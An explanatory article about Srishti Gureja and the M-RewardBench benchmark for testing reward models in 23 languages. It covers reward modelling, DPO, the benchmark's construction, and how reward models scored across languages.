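# Srishti Gureja and the multilingual evaluation of reward models

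## Who Srishti Gureja is, and what reward models do

Srishti Gureja is a machine-learning research engineer, known mainly as joint first author of *M-RewardBench*, a test of how well reward models judge answers in languages other than English. A reward model scores or ranks answers to a prompt. Developers use reward models to train language models because people cannot grade millions of answers. The reward model learns from a smaller number of human judgements and grades the rest. Most reward models learn from English data, and most tests of them are also in English. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated an English benchmark into 23 languages to test whether reward models that judge well in English also judge well in other languages. The models of that year scored lower on the translations.

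### Career and papers

Gureja wrote on an earlier version of her website that she became interested in the inner workings of PyTorch, an open-source library for building neural networks, in January 2022. Her first public recognition was PyTorch's 2023 contributor award for newcomers, which she shared with the researcher Tim Dettmers.

M-RewardBench began the following year in Expedition Aya, an open research challenge. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, ran the challenge in July and August 2024. Participants got API credits and help starting projects on multilingual models. According to Cohere For AI's *C4AI Newsletter September 2024* (2024), 180 researchers in 28 teams worked for six weeks. Gureja's team won Silver and kept working towards a publication. Two of the judges, Sebastian Ruder and Marzieh Fadaee, later co-authored the paper.

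When Gureja and colleagues released the first version in October 2024, she worked at Writesonic, a company that sells AI writing tools, and belonged to Cohere For AI's volunteer community. The May 2025 version lists her affiliation as Cohere Labs, Cohere For AI's name since April 2025. She writes on her website that she was a research scholar at Cohere until July 2025, working on models that generate code, and then took a short break before looking for new roles.

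The paper has ten authors. Gureja shares first authorship with Lester James Miranda of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The senior authors are Nathan Lambert (also of the Allen Institute), Ruder, Sara Hooker and Fadaee. Miranda and Lambert had worked on RewardBench, the English benchmark the team translated. Gureja and colleagues presented the paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), one of the main conferences on language technology, in Vienna in July 2025.

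Her next paper, from September 2025, studies a different sort of automatic judge, the tests used to filter training data for code models. Developers often have one model write both the solutions and the tests that decide which solutions are good enough to train on. Faulty tests then limit the quality and variety of the training data, a limit that Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) call the "verification ceiling" in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on 70,000 synthetic solutions at a time, plus a fixed set of public ones, and changed the filter between runs. They measured pass@1, the share of problems the trained model solves on its first try. Harder tests, written by a model that had seen a candidate solution and been told to target edge cases, added about 3 points over tests written from the problem description alone. Going from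 one test per problem to two of the same difficulty also added about 3 points, but a third and fourth made the trained model worse, apparently because the stricter filter threw out the hard problems first.

The team also tried accepting imperfect solutions. Relaxing the pass threshold, or having a language model pick the solutions, added 2 to 4 points by their own summary, but relaxing the threshold helped only when the tests were rich. On one difficult benchmark, accepting solutions that passed 70 per cent of the tests gained about 1 point with rich tests and lost half a point with simple ones. Human programmers checked a sample of 300 problems and rated only 21 per cent of the automatic tests both correct and complete. Of the solutions that had failed those tests, 49 per cent passed tests written by junior experts, so the filter had probably been discarding a good deal of usable code. Even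 so, with the problems held fixed, solutions that passed made better training data than solutions that failed, by 3 points. All of this is supervised fine-tuning with no reward model in the training loop, so it bears on reward models only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because in both cases a fallible program determines what a language model learns from.

Gureja has published very little about alignment on her own. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics papers, lists only one paper under *Srishti Gureja*, M-RewardBench. That benchmark is her contribution to alignment, but she made it with a team, and its claims are not hers alone. The code paper also has several authors and is about training data. On her website, she lists her interests as efficient training, hardware design, mixture-of-experts models (networks that use only some of their parts for each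 input) and the theory of reinforcement learning, which she says she has had little chance to try in practice. She doesn't give a view on AI safety there.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Reward modelling starts from comparisons, because people usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer. A labeller sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together form a preference pair. To turn many such pairs into a reward model, developers typically copy an existing language model and replace the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number.

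The pairs contain choices and no scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

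Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of winning. The chance would be 50 per cent if the scores were equal and 95 per cent if A led by 3. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

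A reward model's predicted preference between two answers depends only on the gap between their scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73 per cent as scores of 2 and 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. So if a reward model gives higher scores on average to Spanish answers than to Hindi answers to different prompts, that alone is no evidence that it handles Spanish better. Its performance in the two languages can be compared by how often it puts two answers to the same prompt in the right order.

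### How a wrong score reaches the trained model

In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then does the grading. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty, whose strength researchers write as β, keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $r(x,y)$ the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the best model under the penalty is

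$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

An error in the score goes through the same exponential. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and β is 0.5. If the reward model rates the better answer 1 point higher, the trained model will give that answer about 88 per cent of the time. If it rates the worse answer 1 point higher instead, the trained model will give the worse answer about 88 per cent of the time, and the optimisation itself won't reveal the mistake, because the reward goes up in both cases. Raising β to 2 strengthens the penalty and reduces the worse answer's share to about 62 per cent, but it weakens the effect of correct scores by just as much. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook,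 makes the general point that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the outcome.

The penalty is also meant to keep the language model producing the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately. This assumes that the reward model is accurate near the starting point. A reward model that learned almost entirely from English pairs may be unreliable on answers in Hebrew or Hindi even before the language model's training begins, and staying close to the starting point would then give no protection.

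### DPO and the three kinds of reward model

The model with a single number as its output is a classifier reward model. Gureja and colleagues also tested two other kinds.

One comes out of direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. They turned the formula for the best model around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

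$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term requires a great deal of computation because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. This leaves a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model. DPO raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

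A language model that has gone through DPO can therefore serve as an implicit reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it. An answer whose probability has tripled outranks one whose probability has doubled, even if the second is still more likely. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) found that DPO models used this way varied more than classifiers and did poorly on older collections of human preferences. Tülu 2 70B, a large DPO model, got 52.8 per cent on those collections, little better than guessing, while the leading classifiers got about 74 per cent.

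A generative reward model, also called LLM-as-a-judge, is an ordinary language model prompted to choose the better of two answers. It needs no special training, so any capable chat model can serve as one.

Faulty reward models can also harm DPO training, because they may be used to label its preference pairs. Gureja and colleagues note that multilingual projects typically use a classifier for RLHF or have a generative reward model pick the preferred answers for DPO. If that generative model errs in Turkish, the Turkish pairs carry wrong labels and DPO trains on them. DPO may even make things worse, since it gives most weight to pairs that the language model currently orders against the label, including mislabelled pairs that the language model orders correctly.

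### What RewardBench measures

Before RewardBench, developers mostly tested a reward model on held-out pairs from the same kind of data it was trained on. Lambert and colleagues point out that accuracy on such sets peaks at 60 to 70 per cent because the human labellers disagree. They built RewardBench from pairs in which one answer is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a factual error in the other answer.

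Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. The model scores each answer separately, together with the prompt. Guessing gives 50 per cent. A generative reward model can instead name the better answer directly, and its accuracy is calculated the same way. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, although that gap matters a great deal in reinforcement learning.

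RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four sections:

| Section | Pairs | What the reward model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Tell a thorough, correct reply from a clearly weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Spot answers that look good but miss the actual instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Rank refusals above harmful answers, and helpful answers above needless refusals |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Tell correct code and mathematics from faulty versions |

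Lambert and colleagues compute an accuracy for each section and then average the sections. Because Chat has fewer pairs than Reasoning, each Chat pair counts about four times as much towards the total. They also added the older preference collections to the overall score, at half weight. The best open model in their 2024 paper, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, reached 96.9 per cent on Chat and 76.8 per cent on Chat Hard.

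Scores like these left little room for improvement on the easier sections, and by June 2025 some of the same researchers had written a harder test, *RewardBench 2*, with new human prompts. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that models score about 20 points lower on it on average. They also observe that better scores on reward-model tests had not brought matching gains in the language models trained with those reward models.

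The original RewardBench is in English, so a reward model's accuracy on it gives no direct evidence of how the model would rank the same two answers in Turkish or Hindi. Testing that requires pairs of answers translated into those languages, with labels that are still correct after translation.

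## How M-RewardBench was built and checked

Translating RewardBench took far less work than collecting new preferences in two dozen languages, and it gave every language the same questions. But a preference label that was correct for the English text could be wrong for the translation.

### Translation and filtering

The team translated the pairs with Google Translate, which had ranked above other systems for multilingual data in earlier comparisons. People then reviewed the translations and removed pairs whose prompts contained several translation errors or depended on something specific to English.

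Gureja and colleagues give examples of the prompts they removed. One concerns an invented language whose words mix letters and digits, such as "IL9op", and only makes sense in the Latin alphabet. Another asks for two rhymes for "moon". The chosen answer is "soon" and "loon", but the Spanish words for "moon" and "soon", *luna* and *pronto*, don't rhyme, so an accurate translation makes the answer wrong. A third asks for a restaurant review's grammar to be corrected, and the chosen answer deletes a comma that English doesn't need. Translating the review changes its punctuation, so the mistake may disappear. The team also removed coding questions that Google Translate handles badly, such as those about library documentation or Excel functions.

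| Section | Pairs in RewardBench | Pairs in M-RewardBench, per language | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 296 | 62 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 407 | 49 |
| Safety | 740 | 736 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 1,430 | 1 |
| Total | 2,985 | 2,869 | 116 |

The filter removed about 4 per cent of the pairs overall but 17 per cent of those in Chat. Reasoning, which consists of code and mathematics, lost a single pair, so nearly all the discarded coding questions must have come from the other sections. The remaining Chat pairs translate fairly well, so scores on that section may make multilingual conversation look easier to judge than it is.

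Each of the 23 language versions has the same 2,869 pairs, which makes 65,987 in all. Another 800 pairs about translation, from a separate dataset, bring the total to 66,787. The team's *Expedition 24* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, gives the rounded total of 66,800.

The paper's table of languages has only 22 entries, and English isn't among them. The entry for Chinese lists two scripts and two ratings of how much data exists, so the 23rd version is probably Chinese in a second script. Fourteen of the 22 languages are Indo-European. The table lists 16 of the 22 as high-resource, six (Greek, Hebrew, Indonesian, Korean, Romanian and Ukrainian) as mid-resource, and none as low-resource. The benchmark therefore gives no direct evidence about languages such as Swahili or Amharic, where reward models have had much less text to learn from.

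### The translation pairs

RewardBench has no questions that involve two languages. To add some, Gureja and colleagues used MAPLE, a set of translations scored by professional translators. Zhu, Trenous and colleagues had built MAPLE to improve a language model's translations between English and German and between English and Chinese (*A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models*, 2024).

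MAPLE has five translations of each source sentence, one a reference translation from the test sets of an annual machine-translation competition and four from the language model VicunaMT. Zhu and colleagues favoured sentences that were difficult for VicunaMT and whose four translations differed in quality, because easy sentences would have produced four good translations and little to compare. Two professional translators then scored all five versions side by side, in random order and without knowing where each came from. The scale runs from 1, for incoherent text or text unrelated to the source, to 6, for what a professional would write. The reference usually scored best, but in 21 per cent of cases VicunaMT's main translation scored higher. In one such case, politicians in the English source criticise Twitter for letting tweets stay visible, while in the Chinese reference they criticise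 it for not deleting tweets promptly.

Gureja and colleagues turned these scores into preference pairs. For an easy pair, they took the highest-scoring translation of a sentence as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, requiring a gap of at least 0.25. For a hard pair, they took two of the remaining three translations with scores close together but at least 0.5 apart, and labelled the higher one as chosen. The larger minimum makes sense for hard pairs because a small gap between two middling translations might be noise in the scoring, while the best and worst of five are usually far apart anyway. The team made 100 easy and 100 hard pairs for each of the four directions and put each source sentence into one of MAPLE's 31 templates for requesting a translation.

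These 800 pairs have the most reliable non-English labels in the benchmark, because bilingual readers scored the same texts that the reward model compares. But the pairs cover only German and Chinese, which both have plenty of data, and most of the weaker translations contain mistakes typical of one fairly small model. A reward model could do well on these pairs and still miss the errors of a newer translation model.

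### Checking the labels

The other pairs inherited their labels from English. To see whether speakers of other languages would agree with those labels, Gureja and colleagues ran a small case study. Authors who were native or expert speakers of Indonesian and Spanish gave their own preferences on 50 randomly drawn pairs. They compared these with the English labels and with the choices of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. One Indonesian prompt asks for the best way to "destroy" an opponent at chess. One answer offers tips for playing better, and the other refuses because harming or destroying people is unethical, even metaphorically. The paper's text describes the speaker as disagreeing with the English label, but the table's caption describes the disagreement as being with a reward model.

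The two other published examples also pair a refusal with a helpful answer. In one, the user asks what happens if someone deliberately takes a lot of sleeping pills, and the answers are a refusal and a warning that an overdose can kill. The other is about making a herbal remedy for anxiety from valerian or kava. Two English speakers could easily disagree about which answer is better in either case, so these examples are weak evidence that translation spoiled the labels. They may instead reflect different views of when a chatbot should refuse. To separate the two causes, English speakers would have to judge the English versions of the same pairs. Translation could more easily damage the chess prompt, because it tests whether a model recognises a violent word as harmless, and that depends on whether the idiom is as natural in Indonesian as in English.

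Fifty pairs are also too few to show how often labels were wrong. If one label in ten were wrong, the sample would contain only about five errors. Checking two languages also can't establish the error rate in the other 21.

### What machine translation gains and loses

Using the same pairs in every language ensures that differences in a reward model's scores aren't caused by some languages having questions about harder subjects. If the questions had been collected separately, a model might score lower in Turkish than in English only because the Turkish questions were harder.

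A low score in Turkish could still be due to a bad translation rather than the reward model's weakness in the language. Gureja and colleagues found that reward models scored slightly higher on Google's translations than on those of a weaker system. They take this as support for using Google Translate to approximate human translation, though they acknowledge that they didn't test human translations. The comparison doesn't really support that use. It shows that translation quality affects the scores, but not how far Google's output is from a human translator's, or whether the gap is the same in Hebrew as in French.

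Translation also changes what the benchmark tests. People wrote its prompts in English, and speakers of Hindi or Vietnamese may ask about other subjects or mix languages within a sentence. A reward model used in training has to grade text that a language model wrote directly in Hindi, including any awkward phrasing or stray English words. In M-RewardBench, both answers have passed through the same translator, which may remove a difference in fluency that existed in English and can't reproduce the mistakes a model makes when writing in Hindi. This worries me less for Reasoning than for Chat, because a wrong sum is still wrong after translation.

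*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) describes every language version of M-RewardBench as professionally translated by humans, without machine translation. Gureja and colleagues' own account contradicts this. The mistake matters because the study compares the scores that reward models give to the same content in 23 languages. If Google Translate does better in some languages than in others, part of any difference in scores could come from the translations.

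### MM-Eval, a benchmark designed for multilingual use

Another team released a benchmark in the same month, October 2024, and took nearly the opposite approach. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-EVAL*, argue against translating whole preference datasets by machine, because mistranslations and stilted phrasing can sway the reward model or make the original label wrong. The two teams had a member in common, Shayekh Bin Islam. MM-Eval's main part has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, though no subset covers all 18:

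| Subset | Pairs | Languages | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,970 | 11 | Right and wrong solutions that a language model wrote in the language of the question |
| Chat | 444 | 7 | Conversations that people wrote and ranked |
| Linguistics | 450 | 6 | Questions on rhyme, alphabetical order and words that sound alike |
| Language Hallucination | 1,203 | 7 | Good answers, and copies with words from other languages inserted |
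| Safety | 914 | 10 | Newly written refusals, and machine-translated harmful answers |

The Linguistics subset contains the kind of question that Gureja and colleagues had to discard. A question asking for a rhyme for "moon" can't be translated, but annotators can compile rhyming words in each language and write new questions from them. Language Hallucination tests for an answer that switches to another language partway through, a fault that translated pairs would rarely contain.

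A drawback of this approach appears in the Reasoning results, where reward models tended to do better in languages with less data. Son and colleagues attribute this to the language model's wrong solutions being less convincing in those languages, and so easier to reject. Differences between languages on that subset therefore reflect both the reward model's ability and the difficulty of the pairs, a problem that M-RewardBench's parallel design avoids.

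Son and colleagues also used machine translation. For the Safety subset, they translated the prompts and harmful answers with Google Translate but had GPT-4o-mini write the refusals directly in each language, which made the refusals more fluent. They argue that the labels are still right because the refusals are both safer and better written. That's true, but a reward model could pick the refusal for its fluency without recognising the danger in the other answer.

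A further subset uses parallel text in 122 languages, with 50 pairs in each. It draws on reading-comprehension tests that humans had translated. The chosen answer is an intact test, and the rejected one combines a passage, question and options from different tests. Son and colleagues use it to measure whether a reward model separates good answers from bad ones equally well in every language. If $\Delta S_i$ is the average score of chosen answers minus that of rejected answers in language $i$, their Language Consistency Index over $N$ languages is

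$$\text{LCI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta S_i}{\max_j \Delta S_j}$$

Gaps of 4, 3 and 2 points in three languages give an index of 0.75, and equal gaps give 1. Son and colleagues found that the gap tended to shrink in languages with less data, as good answers lost points and bad ones gained them. Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade answers, gave one intact test 5 out of 5 in English but 1 out of 5 in Malayalam, with the explanation that the question had nothing to do with the passage. The index detects such failures even when the model still ranks the pair correctly. It would miss a reward model that added a point to every Malayalam answer, good or bad, because the gap would stay the same.

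Son and colleagues also tested which benchmark better predicts a reward model's usefulness. They had a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, write 32 answers to each question in a multilingual set of competition mathematics, and had five reward models pick the best answer. The reward models' results on this task correlated closely with their MM-Eval rankings ($R^2 = 0.848$, $p = 0.027$) but were almost unrelated to their rankings on RewardBench and M-RewardBench. This is only modest evidence against M-RewardBench, because five reward models are very few for a correlation and the task suited MM-Eval, whose Reasoning subset also consists of mathematics solutions from a Qwen2.5 model. A comparison on chat or safety, with more reward models, would be a fairer test.

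## What the benchmark measured across languages

All the reward models that Gureja and colleagues tested in 2024 did worse on average in the other languages than in English. The scores are now out of date. The best 2024 model averaged 83.5 per cent, while *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports 90.8 per cent for a newer one. But the 2024 results cover 23 models in 22 languages, enough detail to check where the losses came from.

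### The drop from English

Generative reward models scored about 3 per cent lower on average in the multilingual evaluation than in English, while classifier and implicit reward models both scored more than 8 per cent lower. The largest drop was 6 per cent for a generative model and over 13 per cent for each of the other two kinds. English scores still predicted the multilingual ranking well, with a correlation of 0.92. A developer who chose a reward model by its English score would usually have got one of the better multilingual ones, but would have overestimated its accuracy in other languages.

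The models' accuracy varied by language. GPT-4 Turbo, the highest-scoring judge, ranged from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. Tülu 2.5 13B, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, ranged from 56.3% in Hindi to 75.2% in Portuguese. It came within about a point of Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger judge, in Portuguese, but got about 44 of every 100 pairs wrong in Hindi, where guessing would miss 50.

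### Judges and classifiers of the same size

Gureja and colleagues suggest that classifiers and implicit reward models may generalise less well across languages than judges do. This is hard to confirm from their sample because the three types of model also differ in size. The 14 judges include GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama models with 70 billion parameters and a Cohere model with 104 billion, while the four classifiers have between 7 and 13 billion.

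The classifiers also scored higher despite their larger drops, averaging 70.2 per cent outside English, against 68.8 for all the judges and 63.9 for the seven judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The most comparable pair is URM Llama 3.1 8B, the best classifier, and Llama 3.1 8B used as a judge. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), URM extends an earlier reward model that was itself a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so the two share a starting point. URM averaged 76.2 and the judge 63.8. URM scored higher in every language except Hebrew, where it scored 64.0 and the judge 64.1.

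Weak models also distort the average drops, because a model near 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, can't fall much further. A fall from 90 to 82 is 8 points, or a fifth of the model's lead over guessing, while a fall from 60 to 57 is only 3 points but 30 per cent of the lead. Three of the judges averaged below 61 per cent outside English, so their drops were necessarily small, which makes judges as a group look more robust. Qwen1.5 4B, which averaged 53.3 per cent, is a similar case in the implicit group.

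The finding that the judges were more consistent across languages is better supported. Every judge's scores varied less from language to language than those of any classifier, and GPT-4 Turbo was far too accurate for a floor effect to explain its consistency. The cause could still be the size or training data of the strongest judges. The judges also had help from their prompt, which named the language of the question and told them to check that the answers were in the right language. The classifiers received only the question and the answer.

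### Which categories fell

The October 2024 version of the paper gives the drop in each category for the ten best models. Seven were judges, two were classifiers and one was an implicit reward model. Their average drops, in percentage points, were:

| Category | Seven judges | Three other models | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.5 | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Chat Hard | 5.9 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Safety | 4.7 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
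| Reasoning | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The paper's text gives the Chat Hard drop as 5.96, but that is the Safety average from its table, and the correct figure is 5.60. The May 2025 version replaced one of the ten models, Aya 23 35B, with the newer Aya Expanse 32B but kept the old averages. Recalculating them gives drops of about 6.3 for Chat, 5.7 for Chat Hard, 5.7 for Safety and 2.1 for Reasoning. The drops for the first three categories are too close to rank.

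Most of the difference between judges and the other models comes from the Chat category. URM lost 20.8 points there and the implicit model, Tülu 2 13B DPO, lost 20.4, while no judge lost more than 2.8. On Chat Hard, the judges lost slightly more than the others. If the four categories count equally, the judges' average drop is about 5 points smaller than the other models'. If every pair counts equally, the gap shrinks to about 3 points because Chat is a small category.

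Scores fell least on Reasoning, probably because code and equations look much the same in any language. GPT-4 Turbo and Tülu 2 13B DPO scored about a point higher on the translated Reasoning pairs than on the English ones.

### Equal scores, different choices

A model can have the same accuracy in two languages and still get different pairs wrong. To detect this, Gureja and colleagues compared each model's choices in English with its choices on the same pairs in the other languages. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

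$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the two sets of choices agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if they were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Suppose a model has 80 per cent accuracy in both English and Turkish on the same 100 pairs. By chance, it would be right in both languages on 64 pairs and wrong in both on 4, so $p_e$ is 0.68. If it gets the same 20 pairs wrong in both languages, its choices agree on all 100 and kappa is 1. If only 10 of the errors are on the same pairs, its choices agree on 80 and kappa is about 0.38. If none are, its choices agree on 60 and kappa is −0.25.

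None of the models reached a kappa of 1, and the more accurate model wasn't always the more consistent one. Gemma 2 9B averaged 76.6 per cent accuracy outside English, against 71.8 for Llama 3 70B, but Llama 3 70B's choices in other languages matched its English choices more often.

The team also looked at Indonesian pair by pair, using six of the strongest judges. Agreement was weak or worse than chance on many pairs, and most of the disagreement was in Chat. But the judges' accuracy fell least in Chat, so pairs they got right only in translation must have offset some of their new errors.

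Kappa can overstate how much a model's choices differ between languages. If a model is right on 95 per cent of pairs in each of two languages but never wrong on the same pair in both, it makes the same choice on 90 per cent of pairs, yet its kappa is slightly negative. Low values in an easy category like Chat may come from a few pairs.

### Judging translations

The models ranked differently on the 800 translation pairs than on the main benchmark. GPT-4o (82.5 per cent) and GPT-4 Turbo (82.2) led, but all four classifiers made the top ten in the October 2024 version. One of them, Eurus RM 7B, scored 80.0, compared with an average of 67.3 on the main benchmark. The classifiers averaged 78.7 and the seven small judges, which are similar in size, averaged 65.4, a larger gap than on the main benchmark.

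Every leading model did much worse on the hard pairs than on the easy ones. GPT-4o got 87 to 98 per cent of the easy pairs right, depending on the direction of translation, and 61 to 80 per cent of the hard ones. On the hard German pairs, many models scored close to chance.

Most models judged translations from English more accurately than translations into English. The paper describes the opposite pattern for hard German pairs, but in the full results only 7 of the 23 models did better on translations from German into English. With about 100 pairs per direction and difficulty, a gap of a few points could easily be chance, but some gaps are much too large for that. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 85 on hard translations from English into Chinese and 52 on hard translations from Chinese into English. Each direction has its own pairs, though, and the differences in quality may have been easier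 to see in the Chinese texts.

### How much the translator matters

Gureja and colleagues compared Google Translate with a weaker translator, the open model NLLB 3.3B. Across ten reward models, scores were 1 to 3 points higher with Google's translations than with NLLB's. The top score was 83.5 with Google and 81.2 with NLLB.

The judges' average loss from English was only about 3 per cent, so most of it could disappear if perfect translations improved on Google's by as much as Google's improved on NLLB's. The classifiers' losses of over 8 per cent are too large for translation quality to explain most of them.

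### Resource level, family and script

According to the paper's text, Portuguese has the highest average score (68.7) and Arabic the lowest (62.8). These figures don't match the full results table, where averaging the 23 models gives Portuguese 70.5, just ahead of Spanish and French, and Arabic 66.1. Five languages score below Arabic in the table: Turkish (65.6), Greek (65.0), Hindi (64.7), Hebrew (64.4) and Persian (64.1).

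Gureja and colleagues report that reward models tend to do better in languages with more data. They use a scale on which class 5 languages have the most data, and nearly all the languages in M-RewardBench are in classes 3 to 5. The recalculated averages show a small trend in this direction, with clear exceptions. Romanian and Ukrainian, both in class 3, averaged 68.6 and 68.4, about 4 points above Hindi and Persian, which are in class 4.

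Script fits the scores better. This table splits each resource class by script, leaving out Chinese (68.1) because its two scripts have different classes:

| Resource class | Latin or Cyrillic script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.1 (German, French, Spanish) | 67.4 (Japanese) |
| 4 | 68.7 (eight languages) | 65.0 (Hindi, Korean, Persian) |
| 3 | 68.5 (Indonesian, Romanian, Ukrainian) | 65.1 (Arabic, Greek, Hebrew) |

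Within each class, languages in Latin or Cyrillic script score about 3 points higher. Languages in classes 3 and 4 score almost the same when script is held fixed. The main exception is Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet but scores badly.

The paper's comparison of language families is harder to interpret. Indo-European languages have one of the two highest family averages, but they range from Portuguese at the top to Persian at the bottom. Turkish is the only Turkic language in the benchmark and Chinese the only Sino-Tibetan one, so the averages for those families can't separate the effect of the family from that of the single language.

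Script may not be the cause either. Google Translate could be worse at Hindi and Persian than at Romanian, and the language models on which the reward models are built were trained on different amounts of each language. The classifiers' scores provide some evidence for the training explanation. URM, built on Llama, got 72.9 in Hindi but only 64.0 in Hebrew. BTRM Qwen 2 7B, built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 60.9 in Hindi and 70.3 in Hebrew. If the scripts or the translations alone explained the scores, the same languages should have been hard for both.

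### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Some newer models score much higher. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them on M-RewardBench before using them in training experiments. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, averaged 88.2 per cent across the 23 language versions, 12 points above the best classifier of 2024 and nearly 5 above GPT-4 Turbo. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, used as a judge, averaged 90.8 per cent. But Magistral-Small-2509, a judge from September 2025, averaged only 78.9 per cent.

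The classifier's scores are still less even across languages than the judge's. The classifier averages 90.7 in the six western European languages that Zhang and colleagues list separately and, calculating from its overall score, about 87.3 in the other 17 versions. The judge's corresponding averages are 91.3 and 90.6.

Zhang and colleagues give no English score for either model, so the judge's remaining gap is unknown. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 93.7 for the classifier on the English RewardBench, which puts its gap at about 5.5 points. This gap is approximate because different teams measured the two scores and the English benchmark includes the 116 pairs that M-RewardBench leaves out.

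More English scores come from Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, who trained judges in 72 languages. They collected over 3 million public examples and had GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, write out its reasoning and a verdict for each. They kept examples that it judged correctly in every combination of prompt and reasoning language, dropped those that a smaller model could solve consistently, and selected 100,000 for training. Because they also started from Qwen3 models, their results allow another comparison of reward models with the same base, Qwen3-8B:

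| Reward model built on Qwen3-8B | English RewardBench | M-RewardBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no further training | 88.8 | 86.6 | 2.2 |
| Judge trained on English data (R3) | 88.8 | 85.9 | 2.9 |
| Judge trained on 72 languages (MR3) | 90.5 | 88.4 | 2.1 |
| Classifier (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 93.7 | 88.2 | 5.5 |

As in 2024, the classifier's score drops more than the judges' scores between English and other languages. But its English score is higher than theirs, and in other languages it still beats the untrained judge and roughly ties with the one trained on 72 languages.

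Anugraha and colleagues credit multilingual training with narrowing the gap. It did so compared with training only on English, but compared with the untrained model, it did so mainly at the smallest size, 4 billion parameters, where the gap shrank from 3.5 points to 2.1. At 14 billion, the gap grew slightly, from 1.3 points to 1.6, although both scores improved. The 14-billion model scored 89.2 on M-RewardBench, 0.1 above GPT-OSS-120B, which had written its training examples. Some of the improvement may come from familiar material, because the training data include translated problems from the same programming and mathematics collections used for M-RewardBench's Reasoning section.

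All these judges read their instructions and reasoned in English, whatever the language of the answers. Using English worked best both before and after training. Judges that reasoned in the language of the answers improved most from the training but still performed worse.

Good models are also harder to tell apart when they score near 90, because some of the labels are disputable. In the 2025 version of their paper, Gureja and colleagues report that native speakers agreed with 84 per cent of the labels in Hindi, 87 per cent in Indonesian and 80 per cent in Spanish before filtering and corrections. Afterwards they agreed with 94, 95 and 98 per cent. The team discussed disagreements with the speakers in between, so independent readers might agree less.

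A judge can also score high on M-RewardBench and still have weaknesses that translated pairs rarely expose. Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, a judge trained on 13 languages, scored 89.0 on M-RewardBench but only 76.3 on MM-Eval, the benchmark from Son and colleagues that includes rhymes and answers with stray foreign words. The 14-billion-parameter MR3 judge scored almost the same on M-RewardBench but got 86.1 on MM-Eval.

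## What later experiments imply for multilingual preference tuning

Gureja and colleagues didn't tune any language models with the reward models they tested, and they write that it is unclear whether a high M-RewardBench score leads to a better multilingual model. They also infer that multilingual reward models need high-quality, diverse data, because reward models scored higher on better translations of the test and in languages with more resources. But neither comparison varied the preference data used to train the reward models. Later experiments did, and they cast doubt on the idea that each language needs its own preference data.

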